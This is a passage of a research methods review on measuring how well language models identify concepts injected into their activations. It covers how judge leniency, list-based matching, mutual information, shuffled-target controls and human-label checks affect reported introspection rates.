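Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have introduced systematic biases into their results. Neither they nor Lederman and Mahowald report comparing their judge's verdicts with human labels, so it is unknown how often their judges wrongly accept or reject a name. Rivera and Africa checked 200 answers by hand, but only for detection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues collected human labels for names, but only for one-word answers about concrete concepts.

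A difference between conditions can be less vulnerable to judge errors than a single low rate. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok." before the question with the target word, such as "Bread." In Qwen3-235B, correct identification at layer 35 rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. A permissive judge may have inflated both figures, but it is unlikely to have produced a gain this large if it made the same mistakes in both conditions. The 6.1% is less reliable, because a few wrongly accepted names in every hundred answers could account for most of it.

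## Choosing the target from a list of candidates

Rubrics, synonym lists and thresholds all require someone to decide how close a name must be to the target. In another experiment, Lindsey avoided that decision by giving the judge ten words, including the target, and asking which was most related to the model's answer.

### Ten-word matching

The experiment tested whether a model can distinguish an injected thought from text it is reading. The prompt contained an ordinary sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word the model thought about when reading it. Lindsey injected a vector for an unrelated concept only on the sentence's tokens, so the vector was inactive while the model answered. He limited the answer to five tokens, which left little room for hedges or lists.

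If the target is "snow" and the model answers "cold", the grading works like this:

1. A program picks nine distractors at random from the other 49 concepts in the study, such as "denim" and "trumpets".
2. Claude Sonnet 4 receives the answer "cold" and the ten words, with nothing to mark "snow" as the target.
3. It replies with the listed word that it considers most related to "cold".
4. The program marks the trial correct if the reply contains "snow".

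The judge never passes or fails an answer, so it doesn't have to decide whether the answer is "closely related" to the target. It also can't search the answer for signs of the target, because it isn't told which candidate is the target.

Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and concepts. When he compared models, he counted a trial only if the model could also repeat the sentence word for word when asked. Every model scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The Opus models did much worse when he removed the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt, so he treats the result as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is. The question also assumes that the model has a word in mind, so it tests identification but not detection.

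### Why unrelated answers succeed at most 10% of the time

The judge must pick one of the ten candidates, so even a meaningless answer sometimes succeeds. The advantage over an open-ended rubric is that we know how often this happens. If we draw the target and the distractors at random from the same list, each candidate is equally likely to be the target, so when the answer is unrelated to the target, the judge picks correctly with probability 1/10. If the judge replies with a word that isn't one of the candidates, the trial fails, which can only lower this rate.

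When the judge chooses the target from a list, the chance rate is known even for a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose the model always says "apple", and the judge picks "vegetables" whenever that word is on the list. "Vegetables" appears on 20% of the lists but is the target on only 2% of trials, so that pick is right one time in ten. Under a lenient rubric, someone would have to label answers to find out how often "apple" passes.

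Random pairing also keeps the content of the sentences from favoring the target. The sentences include "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" and "Lightning flashed across the night sky", so a model might well answer "bread" or "storm" without any injection. Because Lindsey paired sentences and concepts at random, these answers match the target no more often than other guesses.

The 10% limit fails if the target and the distractors come from different lists. If most targets were foods and most distractors were tools, a model that always said "apple" would score far above 10%. The target's position must also be random, in case the judge prefers words near the top. The program would wrongly accept "xylophones" when the target is "phones", but this has almost no effect, because fewer than one trial in 200 has "phones" as the target and "xylophones" as a distractor.

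Knowing the guessing rate also makes it possible to correct for it. If a model gives an informative answer on a share k of trials, the judge always matches those answers correctly, and the rest are unrelated to the target, the measured success rate is

a = k + (1 − k)/10

so a measured 55% corresponds to a k of 50%.

Scores also need correcting when researchers report only the best of many settings. In 50 trials, a model that guesses at random gets five right on average, but has about a 2.5% chance of getting ten or more, a score of at least 20%. If a researcher tried five strengths at each of ten layers and the results were independent, a guessing model would have about a 71% chance of reaching 20% in at least one setting. Lindsey reports each model at its best layer and strength, so a score of 20% would be weak evidence that the model did better than guessing. Requiring the model to repeat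 the sentence as well makes such lucky scores somewhat less likely.

### Distractors and difficulty

The answer "cold" is easy to match to "snow" when the other candidates are words like "denim" and "trumpets". It is much harder to match if the list also contains "frosts", because "cold" fits both equally well. With nine random distractors, "frosts" appears on only about 18% of the lists for "snow", so "cold" usually succeeds.

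A vague topic can therefore score almost as well as an exact name. The table shows how a model scores if it answers "weather" whenever the target is "lightning", "snow" or "frosts". This assumes that the judge always matches an exact name correctly and, when the answer is "weather", is equally likely to choose any of the weather words on the list.

| Words the judge chooses from | Unrelated answer | "Weather" | Exact name |
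|---|---|---|---|
| The target and nine random distractors | 10% | 83% | 100% |
| All 50 concepts | 2% | 33% | 100% |
| Lightning, snow and frosts | 33% | 33% | 100% |

With nine random distractors, the model that identifies only the topic scores 17 points lower than the one that identifies the word. With only the three weather words, the topic-only model does no better than chance. A high score with random distractors therefore shows that the answers contain information about the target, but not that the model identified it. Ranking the target by embedding similarity has the same weakness, although a longer list of concepts reduces it.

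*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) used difficult distractors in a study of names for concepts. Eight annotators saw the words that are unusually common when a concept is present, then rated five possible names for it: one written by a language model, two written by people, and two distractors. One distractor was the name of a neighbouring concept by embedding, and the other was the name of a nearby concept in the study's classification. Because the annotators rated each name instead of choosing one, two good names could both score highly.

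Difficult distractors can make the guessing rate unreliable, however. If each list consists of the target and its nearest neighbours, the target will often be the most central word, and a judge might favour it whatever the model answered. It is safer to divide the concepts into fixed groups, such as the three weather words, and use the same list for every target in a group. Each word is then the target equally often, and the guessing rate is one divided by the size of the group.

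### Showing the list to the tested model

In Lindsey's experiment, only the judge sees the ten words, so the tested model has to produce a name without help, which psychologists call recall. If the model chooses from the list instead, the task becomes recognition, which people usually find easier. This removes the need for a judge, but it also puts the target word in the prompt, and the model only has to find the option that best fits whatever trace the injection left.

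In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, could recognize an injected concept in a list. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming or music) while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector, showed the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection", and asked for a number.

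Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated each trial five times with the list in a different order. This makes it unlikely that the injected vector pushes the model directly to write the answer, since a vector for "love" would have to favour the digit 3 in one order and 7 in another. They accept that the injected concept may persist in the stored activations, where later layers can match it to the list. A correct choice is therefore evidence that the content is available to the model, but not that the model monitors its own thoughts.

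Shuffling also reduces the effect of a model's preference for certain positions or labels. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked models which of several sentences contained an injection and moved the injection through every position. A model that always chose the first sentence would score exactly at chance.

But the labels can affect accuracy a lot even when guessing can't help. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, models had to report which of ten positions contained an injection. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly on 71.6% of trials when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, and on only 27.2% when they were number words in a random order. Both rates are well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the gap between them suggests that a poor score on a list may partly reflect trouble with the labels.

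### Mutual information

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured success by mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reduces our uncertainty about the injected concept. The calculation starts from a confusion table, with a row for each injected concept and a column for each choice. If P(i, j) is the share of trials on which researchers inject concept i and the model chooses j, then

MI = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

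where P(i) is the overall share of trials with concept i, P(j) is the overall share with choice j, and the sum covers every cell of the table. The result is in bits. With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

Here are three invented models, each with 100 injections of "bread" and 100 of "music".

| Model | After "bread": chooses bread / music | After "music": chooses bread / music | Accuracy | Mutual information |
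|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Usually swaps the two | 20 / 80 | 80 / 20 | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Always chooses bread | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 50% | 0 bits |

For the first model, each correct cell holds 0.4 of the trials and each wrong cell holds 0.1, and every row and column total is 0.5. The sum is 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits.

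The third model gets no credit for its default guess, although its accuracy is 50%. The second model scores as well as the first because its errors are consistent, so anyone who knew the pattern could work out which concept the researchers had injected. But the model gives the wrong name 80% of the time. Mutual information therefore measures whether a model's choices depend on the injected concept, and checking whether they are correct still requires looking at the diagonal of the table.

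Ferrara gave models a closed set of categories and asked them to choose what kind of thing had changed. He measured both accuracy and macro-F1, which is the average of the scores for each category. A model that always chooses the most common category scores badly on the others, and consistent wrong answers get no credit.

Calculating mutual information from sampled answers also requires many answers, because chance patterns in a small sample can look like information. With only ten answers per concept, a model that guesses at random among nine concepts would appear to provide about 0.6 bits on average. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using the probability that the model assigns to each number instead of one sampled answer.

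### How well Qwen recognised nine concepts

The mutual information was 0.61 bits with a plain prompt that correctly described the injection. It rose to 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum, when the researchers added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

A model can score about one bit while recognising few concepts. If it answered "truth" for five of the nine concepts, including truth, and "programming" for the other four, including programming, it would score 0.99 bits while naming only two correctly.

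The results for individual concepts partly resemble this example. With the document, Qwen assigned 99.7% of the probability to "programming" when programming was injected and 95.6% to "truth" when truth was injected. But together these two options also received about 75% of the probability on average across all nine injections. "Cats" and "bread" received less than 1% even when they were correct. "Death" received less when death was injected (5.9%) than on average (10.7%). The correct option received about 30% on average, compared with 11% for guessing.

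"Love" is better evidence of recognition than "programming". It received 38.9% of the probability when it was correct and 4.8% on average, a ratio of about 8. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call this ratio the lift. The lift for "programming" was only 2.3, because the model often chose it after other injections too.

The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. It described concepts as echoing or lingering and included a text about the history of introspection in human psychology. With this prompt, "death" rose to 89%, although "cats" and "bread" still failed. A concept that seems unrecognisable under one prompt may therefore be easy to recognise under another. The best scores were lower in two larger models, at 0.92 bits for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.19 bits for Qwen2.5-72B.

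These figures describe the inside of the model, not what it would have written. The researchers applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to layer 62 of 64, around where the information peaked before falling sharply in the last layers. They also removed the "no injection" option and rescaled the other nine probabilities to add up to 100%, so Qwen could have received full credit for how it ranked the concepts even if it was almost certain that there was no injection.

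For these reasons, and because recognition differs from recall, the results aren't comparable with the 20% success rate for Opus 4.1, which had to detect the injection and name the concept unaided. A fair comparison would give the same model both tasks, with the same injections but in separate conversations, so that the list couldn't suggest a name. If the model answered "weather" without the list but, given the list, reliably chose "snow" over "frosts" and "lightning", the vague answer would have understated what it could distinguish.

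## How lenient grading raises measured accuracy

When a judge has to pick the target from a list of ten words, a model that guesses scores 10%, and readers can allow for that. A grader that passes or fails free-form names also accepts some wrong answers, but at an unknown rate. If the model rarely names the concept correctly, these wrong answers can make up much of its score.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

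Let p be the true rate of correct naming, s the share of correct names that the grader accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Correct names contribute p·s to the score and all other responses contribute (1 − p)·f, so

observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Rogan and Gladen used this relation in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges.

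Here is an invented example with 1,000 responses, of which 50 name the concept correctly.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct names | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| All other responses | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

The true rate is 5%, but the measured rate is 9.3%, and 48 of the 93 names the grader accepts are wrong. The grader judges 94.7% of the responses correctly, but one that rejected every response would judge 95% correctly. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of a grader's quality when correct names are rare.

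The next table shows what the same grader would report for other models, with s at 90% and f rounded to 5%.

| True rate | Observed rate | Observed rate divided by true rate | Share of accepted names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.9 | 85% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 1.9 | 51% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.95 | 5% |

The inflation is largest when true success is rare, because the grader then has many wrong names to accept and few correct ones to reject. A model that never named a concept correctly would still score 5%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate p equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is one third for this grader. Above that point, the measured score is lower than the true rate. For a worse judge, with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%, Lee and colleagues find that the observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is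 below 75%.

Most published naming rates are well below one third, so false acceptances are the greater danger. The models that Rivera and Africa trained to report injections are an exception. At a true naming rate of 70%, a false acceptance rate of 5% adds only 1.5 percentage points to the measured rate.

Leniency can also make models look more alike. If s and f are the same for two models, the observed difference in accuracy is (s − f) times the true difference, or 85% of it in this example. The ratio between their accuracies shrinks much more. If one model names 10% of concepts correctly and another names 1%, this grader would score them at 13.5% and 5.9%, reducing the ratio from 10 to about 2.3.

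### Why the same grader can distort one condition more

A grader can only accept names that the model gives. This matters when researchers compare a task where the model may decline to name anything with one where it must give a word.

Lenient grading affected Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' comparison of two questions put to Gemma-3-27B. The first asked about injected thoughts, and the model claimed to detect one on 67 of 150 trials. The second asked for the first word that came to mind, so the model had to answer every time. One language-model judge scored the model at 33.3% on the first question and 5.3% on the second, while MiniLM scored it at 34.7% and 15.3%.

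If we treat the judge's verdicts as correct, MiniLM accepted a net 2 of the 17 responses that claimed detection but failed, and 15 of the 142 failures on the other task. The error rates are similar, 12% and 11%, but they add little more than one percentage point to the first score and ten to the second, because the second task produced many more wrong names. The counts are small, and some of the 17 may have failed for describing the concept as visible in the image, so the similarity between the rates could be luck, though the difference in the number of wrong names is not.

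### The supply of related names

A lenient rubric can raise the score a lot only if many wrong names are related to their targets. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found many such names. Their judge sorted 2,569 distinct concept-answer pairs into 236 that named the same thing, 774 that were related and 1,559 that were unrelated. A grader that also accepted related names would have accepted 1,010 pairs instead of 236.

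The naming rate would have risen less than this fourfold increase suggests. Each pair counts once, however often it occurred, and when the concept is "dog", a model probably answers "dog" more often than any one related word. The pairs also include answers to the first-word question, which tends to elicit associations. Still, the person who labelled 307 pairs by hand judged 116 of the 224 wrong names to be related to the target, so a rubric that accepts anything related would count a large share of errors as successes.

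Leniency can also affect which injection strength appears to work. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered a small Gemma model towards the concept "evil" and used a larger one to judge whether the concept was present in its output. The judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad", which made the concept seem to appear earlier than it did. The researchers added examples of related but distinct concepts to the judge's instructions, but doubted that this alone would solve the problem. Concept injection researchers often report the layer and strength with the highest judged score, so a similarly lenient judge could lead them to choose a setting that produces loosely related words rather than correct names.

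### A model that always says "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald's first experiment provides the largest collection of wrong names. They injected each of 821 nouns into Qwen3-235B at 15 layers and five strengths (61,575 trials) and into Llama 3.1 405B at eight layers and four strengths (26,272 trials). They calculated all rates from coherent responses, including those in which the model denied having thoughts. Neither model claimed an injection on a control trial, but there were only 30 controls for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

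Qwen's default guess, "apple", accounted for 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong names. Qwen seems to treat it as a typical word. With no injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% in response to "Name a word", but only 2.1% when asked for the first word that came to mind. The prompt about injected thoughts can't by itself explain the guess, because under that prompt the probability of "apple" never exceeded 0.014% at any layer without an injection. Llama rarely gave "apple" more than 2% on simple requests for a word, yet it was Llama's most common wrong name too. Lederman and Mahowald don't settle on a cause.

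A model could claim detection on every trial and always answer "apple". Exact matching would never mark this answer correct, because "apple" isn't among the 821 targets, but a lenient rubric could do so often. The table counts the targets for which a judge might accept "apple" as being in the "same semantic neighborhood". The groups are illustrative, and the judge in the experiment may have been more or less lenient.

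| What the judge accepts | Targets this adds | Total targets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact word | None | 0 | 0% |
| Fruit | fruit, banana, cherry, lemon | 4 | 0.5% |
| Other foods | bread, sugar, vegetables, burger, butter, chicken, chocolate, cookie, dessert, dough, peanut, pizza, potato, pumpkin, salad, steak, toast, turkey | 22 | 2.7% |
| Drinks and meals | juice, milk, water, coffee, alcohol, champagne, cocktail, liquor, vodka, whiskey, dinner, supper, picnic | 35 | 4.3% |
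| Things that go with apples or food | trees, garden, branch, farmer, basket, kitchen, fridge, restaurant, diner | 44 | 5.4% |

A judge that interpreted "apple" as the company could also accept "computer" and "phone". Even without those matches, this model scores several percent with no information about the injection, which is more than the lowest rates of correct identification in the experiment (1.3% for Qwen and 0.7% for Llama, both at layer 80). The model would also appear to be very good at recognising food, because it would score 100% on food targets and almost nothing on others. Default guesses are therefore especially likely to distort comparisons between categories of concept.

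Accepting default guesses as correct probably added little to Qwen's 13.9% peak. If Qwen said "apple" equally often for every target, the 3,542 rejected cases imply about 160 accepted ones under the food-and-drink reading and about 200 under the widest one, or roughly 0.3% of all trials. "Apple" was also most common at layers 20 to 35, where it made up more than 85% of wrong names at moderate strengths, whereas correct identification peaked at layer 70.

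Even under strict grading, a model can score by giving its default guess if that guess is one of the target concepts. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added a vector that made Gemma more willing to report injections, the false alarm rate under their standard prompt reached 83%, and the reported thoughts included "apple" and "happiness." "Apple" is one of their 150 concepts, so a model that always gave that answer would score 0.7% under exact matching. That is negligible, but the same answer would score 11% on a list of nine concepts that included "apple."

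### Does detection carry content?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection carries little content. The lenient judge makes one part of this argument stronger and another part weaker.

The low naming rate is more convincing because the judge was lenient. A lenient judge rejects few correct names, so s is close to 1 and the observed rate is probably not much below the true rate. By any stricter standard, correct naming probably peaked no higher than 13.9% in Qwen and 12.9% in Llama. But these rates are averages over several strengths, so the rate at the best single strength may be higher.

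Measured accuracy also depends on the denominator. Llama's 12.9% is a share of all coherent responses at layer 30, including those that denied any injection. Llama claimed detection in 31.7% of these responses, so the judge accepted the name in about 41% of claimed detections. The judge's leniency may have inflated that figure. If half of the accepted names were only associates of the injected concept, Llama named the concept itself in about 20% of claimed detections.

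Some claimed detections may come from a general tendency to say yes. In another control, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept and showed the model a conversation between a researcher and a different model, then asked whether that other model had received an injected thought. At many layers, the tested model said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen also claimed in 29% of responses to have hands it could feel. It claimed injected thoughts more often than this at the same setting, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the claimed detections. But when a model says yes for the wrong reason, the lenient rubric can still count its answer as a correct identification on the basis of one loosely related word.

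The judge counted related names as correct, which weakens the evidence from wrong names and inflates the share of them that were "apple". If the judge accepted 1,000 related but wrong names from Qwen, "apple" made up 62% of all its wrong names rather than 75%. If it accepted 2,000, the share was 53%, which would still make "apple" by far the most common error.

The same selection affects their finding that wrong names are more concrete than the injected words. After excluding "apple", the 918 remaining wrong names had an average concreteness of 4.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.70 for the injected words. Related names are often about as concrete as their targets. For example, "honesty" is about as abstract as "truth", but a lenient judge would have marked it correct, which would have excluded it from the comparison. Including such names would probably shrink the difference, though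 by an unknown amount.

### The shuffled-target test

A shuffled-target test measures how often a grader accepts names that have no particular connection with the injection. The researcher pairs each of the model's existing responses with the target from another trial, then runs the same grader with the same rubric.

Under the food-and-drink reading, the grader accepts 4.3% of answers from the model that always says "apple" with the real targets and about 4.3% with shuffled ones. The test therefore correctly shows that these answers contain no information about the injection. If a model scored 13.9% with real targets and 4% with shuffled ones, default guesses couldn't account for most of its successes.

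Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran this test on Gemma's 150 answers. Their judge, like MiniLM, accepted none of the mismatched pairs. With 150 pairs, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 2%. The test also misses the kind of mistake MiniLM often makes, because shuffling mostly produces easy cases, such as "loyalty" paired with "bicycle", rather than hard ones, such as "loyalty" paired with "dog".

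The shuffling test can miss much of the error in this section's first example. Suppose 50 of the 950 unsuccessful responses contain near misses, and the grader accepts 39 of them plus 9 of the other 900, for a total of 48. Shuffling makes almost every pair unrelated, so the test would show an acceptance rate of about 1%. Subtracting that from the measured 9.3% leaves 8.3%, still far above the true 5%.

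Researchers can make the test harder by swapping targets only within groups of similar concepts, such as grading the answers to "lightning" against "snow" and "frosts". If the grader accepts as many answers after the swap as before it, the answers identify the topic but not the concept. Researchers should exclude swaps between near-duplicates such as "youth" and "youths", because those pairs ought to match.

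The test could also help evaluate Lederman and Mahowald's argument. A researcher could take every name that isn't an exact match, including those the judge accepted, and count how many are related to the real target and how many to a shuffled one. Roughly equal counts would support the view that the models had no access to content. A clearly higher count for the real targets would show that the injected concept influenced the names, though the vector could have done this by making related words more likely.

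*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on 14 open models, creates a mismatch by changing the concept in the question rather than the answer key. Its author injected one concept, asked the model about a thought concerning either that concept or a very different one, and measured how far the injection moved the model's preference from "NO" to "YES". No model showed a significantly larger shift when the two concepts matched.

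That experiment doesn't involve grading names, so a lenient rubric can't affect the result. The result is evidence that the "yes" in these models doesn't depend on the specific concept, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's view. But it doesn't show whether a free-form name would have been right. A commenter also objected that the vector stayed active while the models answered, unlike in the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

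### Two results for Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher repeated Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B and reported on a forum that none of 400 injection trials succeeded. Lederman and Mahowald found correct identification in up to 12.9% of coherent responses from the same model. The experiments differed in many ways besides grading, so a stricter judge in the first may not explain the gap.

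| | Study with 821 nouns | Forum replication |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 821 single nouns | "Love" and text in capital letters |
| Layers | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 | 84 in the main test, then 70, 90 and 100 |
| Strengths | 7 to 10 in the main results | 5 to 18 in the main test |
| Judge | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| What counts | An accepted name after a claim of detection | A claim, a correct name, the right order and coherence |
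| Responses in the rate | Coherent ones only | All |
| Result | 0.7% to 12.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 400 |

The layer alone could explain most of the difference. Lederman and Mahowald found the 12.9% rate at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through the model's 126 layers. At layer 80, the closest to the replication's main setting, they found only 0.7%. At that rate, we would expect about three successes in 400 independent trials, and none about 6% of the time. Their denominator also excludes incoherent responses, so the expected number over all trials would be lower.

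The vectors and strengths aren't directly comparable either. The replication's two concepts aren't among the 821 nouns, and they are too few to represent what the model can recognise. The replication also ran the model compressed to eight-bit numbers, and its code may scale the vectors differently, so a strength of 10 may not mean the same thing in both experiments.

The replication's responses suggest that a more lenient rule for names would have changed little. At lower strengths, the text was coherent but didn't mention the concept, so there was no related name to accept. At higher strengths, the model reliably named the concept but wrote nonsense, so those responses failed on coherence. Running both judges on both sets of responses would show how much the grading contributed.

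A success rate of zero can also result from an injection that is too weak, which is easy to mistake for the effect of strict grading. In *Same size, different mind*, a blogger found no successes in 216 trials with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but the injection was roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than in Lindsey's experiment. At the corrected strength, five trials, or 2.3%, met the same grading standard.

The blogger had also replaced the service that ran the judge, after an outage silently turned some grades into failures, so strength may not account for the whole change. With only five successes, a standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 1% to 5%, much wider than the 1.4% to 2.8% in the post. A judge that wrongly accepted just 2% of the 211 failures would add about four successes and nearly double the score.

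### When strict grading hides knowledge

A grader that accepts no wrong names has f = 0, so the observed rate is p·s and the error is proportional to the true rate. In the human check by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, exact matching missed 11% of the correct names, including "cacti" for "cactus" and "world" for "globe". If the true rate is 5%, missing 11% of the correct names lowers the score by about half a percentage point, while accepting 5% of the wrong names raises it by almost five. Strict grading is therefore safer for showing that a weak ability exists.

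Exact matching can distort comparisons between kinds of concept. Suppose a model correctly names 20% of abstract concepts and 12% of concrete ones. If exact matching accepts 95% of the correct concrete names but only half of the correct abstract ones, because the model often uses synonyms for them, measured accuracy is 10% for abstract concepts and 11.4% for concrete ones. The model then seems slightly better with concrete concepts, although it is better with abstract ones. A lenient grader could instead exaggerate the advantage of abstract concepts, so a finding such as Lindsey's, that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, is more convincing if it holds under both exact and lenient grading.

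Strict grading also gives no credit for partial knowledge. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model described "architectural spaces" and then "grand concert halls or amphitheaters". If it had stopped at "grand concert halls", exact matching would have failed the answer, even though concert halls fit few of the other 49 targets. Lindsey considered only two of the 50 answers to that question suggestive of introspective awareness, and this was one of them, so rejecting it would have halved the count.

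A lenient score can reveal such knowledge when compared with the shuffled score. Suppose a model gives the exact word in 2 of 100 responses and a related word in another 25, but only 5 responses are related to shuffled targets. The strict score of 2% correctly shows that the model seldom named the exact concept, but it also makes the model look almost ignorant of the content. The related names show that the injection influenced many more answers.

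No rubric, however lenient, can give credit for a concept that the model doesn't report. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B reported no injected thoughts when the form asked about the injection before the image, even with the same vector, layer and strength as in their main test. They then added a second vector, at a later layer, that made the model more likely to answer "yes". On concepts they hadn't used to build that vector, Gemma now gave the exact word in 34.7% of trials, so its original score of zero came from a failure to report the concept, not from strict grading.

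## Checking a grader against human labels

How much lenient grading has raised a naming rate depends on the grader's two error rates. Researchers can measure both by having people label a sample of the same responses. The human labels are then treated as correct, so careless labelling makes any figure calculated from them unreliable.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

Labellers need written definitions of the match levels before they see any responses, with examples close to each boundary, such as "privacy" for "secrecy". They should record the level of each name so that researchers can later move the cutoff without collecting new labels. Labellers and the grader should follow the same rules, because otherwise a disagreement may come from the difference in rules and not from the grader. *Judging the Judges* built its judge prompts from the guidelines given to its human graders.

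A purely random sample wastes many labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the grader accepted 93, so a random 200 would include only about 19 accepted responses. It is better to sample the accepted and rejected responses separately, for example 60 of the 93 and 140 of the 907. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sampled one output per concept, then added more until each of the judge's labels had enough examples. The judge's labels matched the human labels on 94% of the sample.

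At least two people should label each response separately, without seeing the grader's verdict or the injection settings. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), annotators marked whether they agreed with the judge's prediction, which makes it easy to accept a doubtful verdict. The raters for *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored 1,200 concept-injection outputs using the judge's instructions, without knowing where each output came from. That design is better, but the raters divided the outputs among themselves, apparently with one rater for each, so we can't use the scores to measure how often two people would agree.

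It helps to mix in a few mismatched pairs from a shuffled-target test, because people can be too generous as well. When two labellers disagree, they can discuss the case, as the annotators for *Steering Without Breaking* did, or a third person can decide. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) had three independent annotators sort models' explanations into classes and took the majority. A majority vote is safer because the more confident person may simply win a discussion. Researchers should keep the original labels in either case, because agreement after a discussion doesn't measure how hard the task was.

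### Reweighting an uneven sample

Suppose the labellers find the following in the 200 responses.

| Grader's verdict | Responses labelled | Correct names | Wrong names | Responses each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 of 93 | 29 | 31 | 1.55 |
| Rejected | 140 of 907 | 1 | 139 | 6.48 |

The sample contains many more accepted names than a random sample would, so the raw false acceptance rate of 31/170, or 18%, is far too high. To correct this, we weight each label by the number of responses it represents. The 31 wrong names that the grader accepted then represent about 48 responses, and the 139 it rejected represent about 901, so the corrected false acceptance rate is 48/949, or 5.1%. With the same weights, about 51 names are correct, so the true naming rate is also about 5.1%.

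The false rejection rate is much less certain because it depends on a single response. One correct name among 140 rejected responses is compatible with a true share between almost zero and about 4%. The grader could therefore have missed about 35 correct names instead of six, and a 95% interval for the naming rate runs from about 4% to 8%. Labeling more of the rejected group would help, but most of those responses would be denials or answers like "apple". Labeling a third group, made up of rejected names that an embedding model places close to the target, is more efficient because most of the missed names are probably there.

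Weights are also necessary when people label each distinct pair of concept and answer only once, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did for their 307 pairs. This saves work when a model repeats answers, but the error rate across distinct pairs can differ from the error rate across all responses.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which the grader and the human label match. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for the agreement we would expect by chance:

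κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement expected if both graders accepted names at their actual rates but without looking at the responses. In the earlier table of 1,000 responses, people mark 5% of the responses correct and the grader marks 9.3%, so c is 0.05 × 0.093 + 0.95 × 0.907, or 0.866. Since a is 0.947, κ is about 0.60.

*BLUEX v2* (2026) checks a judge of exam answers using a common scale on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. This grader almost reaches that range, but only 45 of the 93 names it accepts are correct, a precision of 48%. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the 902 wrong responses it rejects, many of which any grader could easily reject.

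The next table applies the same grader, with the same error rates, to models that name the concept more or less often.

| True naming rate | Percent agreement | κ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 95% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 0.60 | 48% |
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.25 | 15% |

Percent agreement rises slightly as the names the grader accepts become less likely to be correct. Kappa (κ) falls, as it should, but it does so even though the grader hasn't changed. A κ measured on a sample with many correct names therefore doesn't apply to a model that rarely names the concept correctly.

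Kappa can also make good agreement look poor. The two annotators for *Steering Without Breaking* agreed on the sentiment of 98% of the samples, but κ was near zero because they gave almost every sample the same label. *CLEV* (2025), a study of judges for short answers, reports a similar case among its human annotators, with 90% agreement and a κ of 0.456.

The two error rates avoid this problem, because they describe the grader separately on correct and wrong names. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting them together with Youden's J. With s for the share of correct names that the grader accepts and f for its false acceptance rate,

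J = s − f

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that ignores the names has a J of 0. The example grader has a high J, 0.85, even though most of the names it accepts are wrong. J helps readers judge whether a correction will be stable, but they also need the precision.

It also helps to check which ratings the judge and people disagree on. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, the judge agreed with people less on whether a text followed its instruction than on the other criteria. Agreement was close to that on the other criteria once the researchers accounted for 176 outputs that people had rated as weakly related to the instruction and the judge had rated as strongly related. For concept names, a similar breakdown by match level would show whether a judge mostly errs by rejecting synonyms or by accepting words that are only associated with the concept.

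### Correcting the observed rate

If researchers know s and f, they can rearrange the formula for the observed rate to recover the true one. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula:

p = (observed − f) / (s − f)

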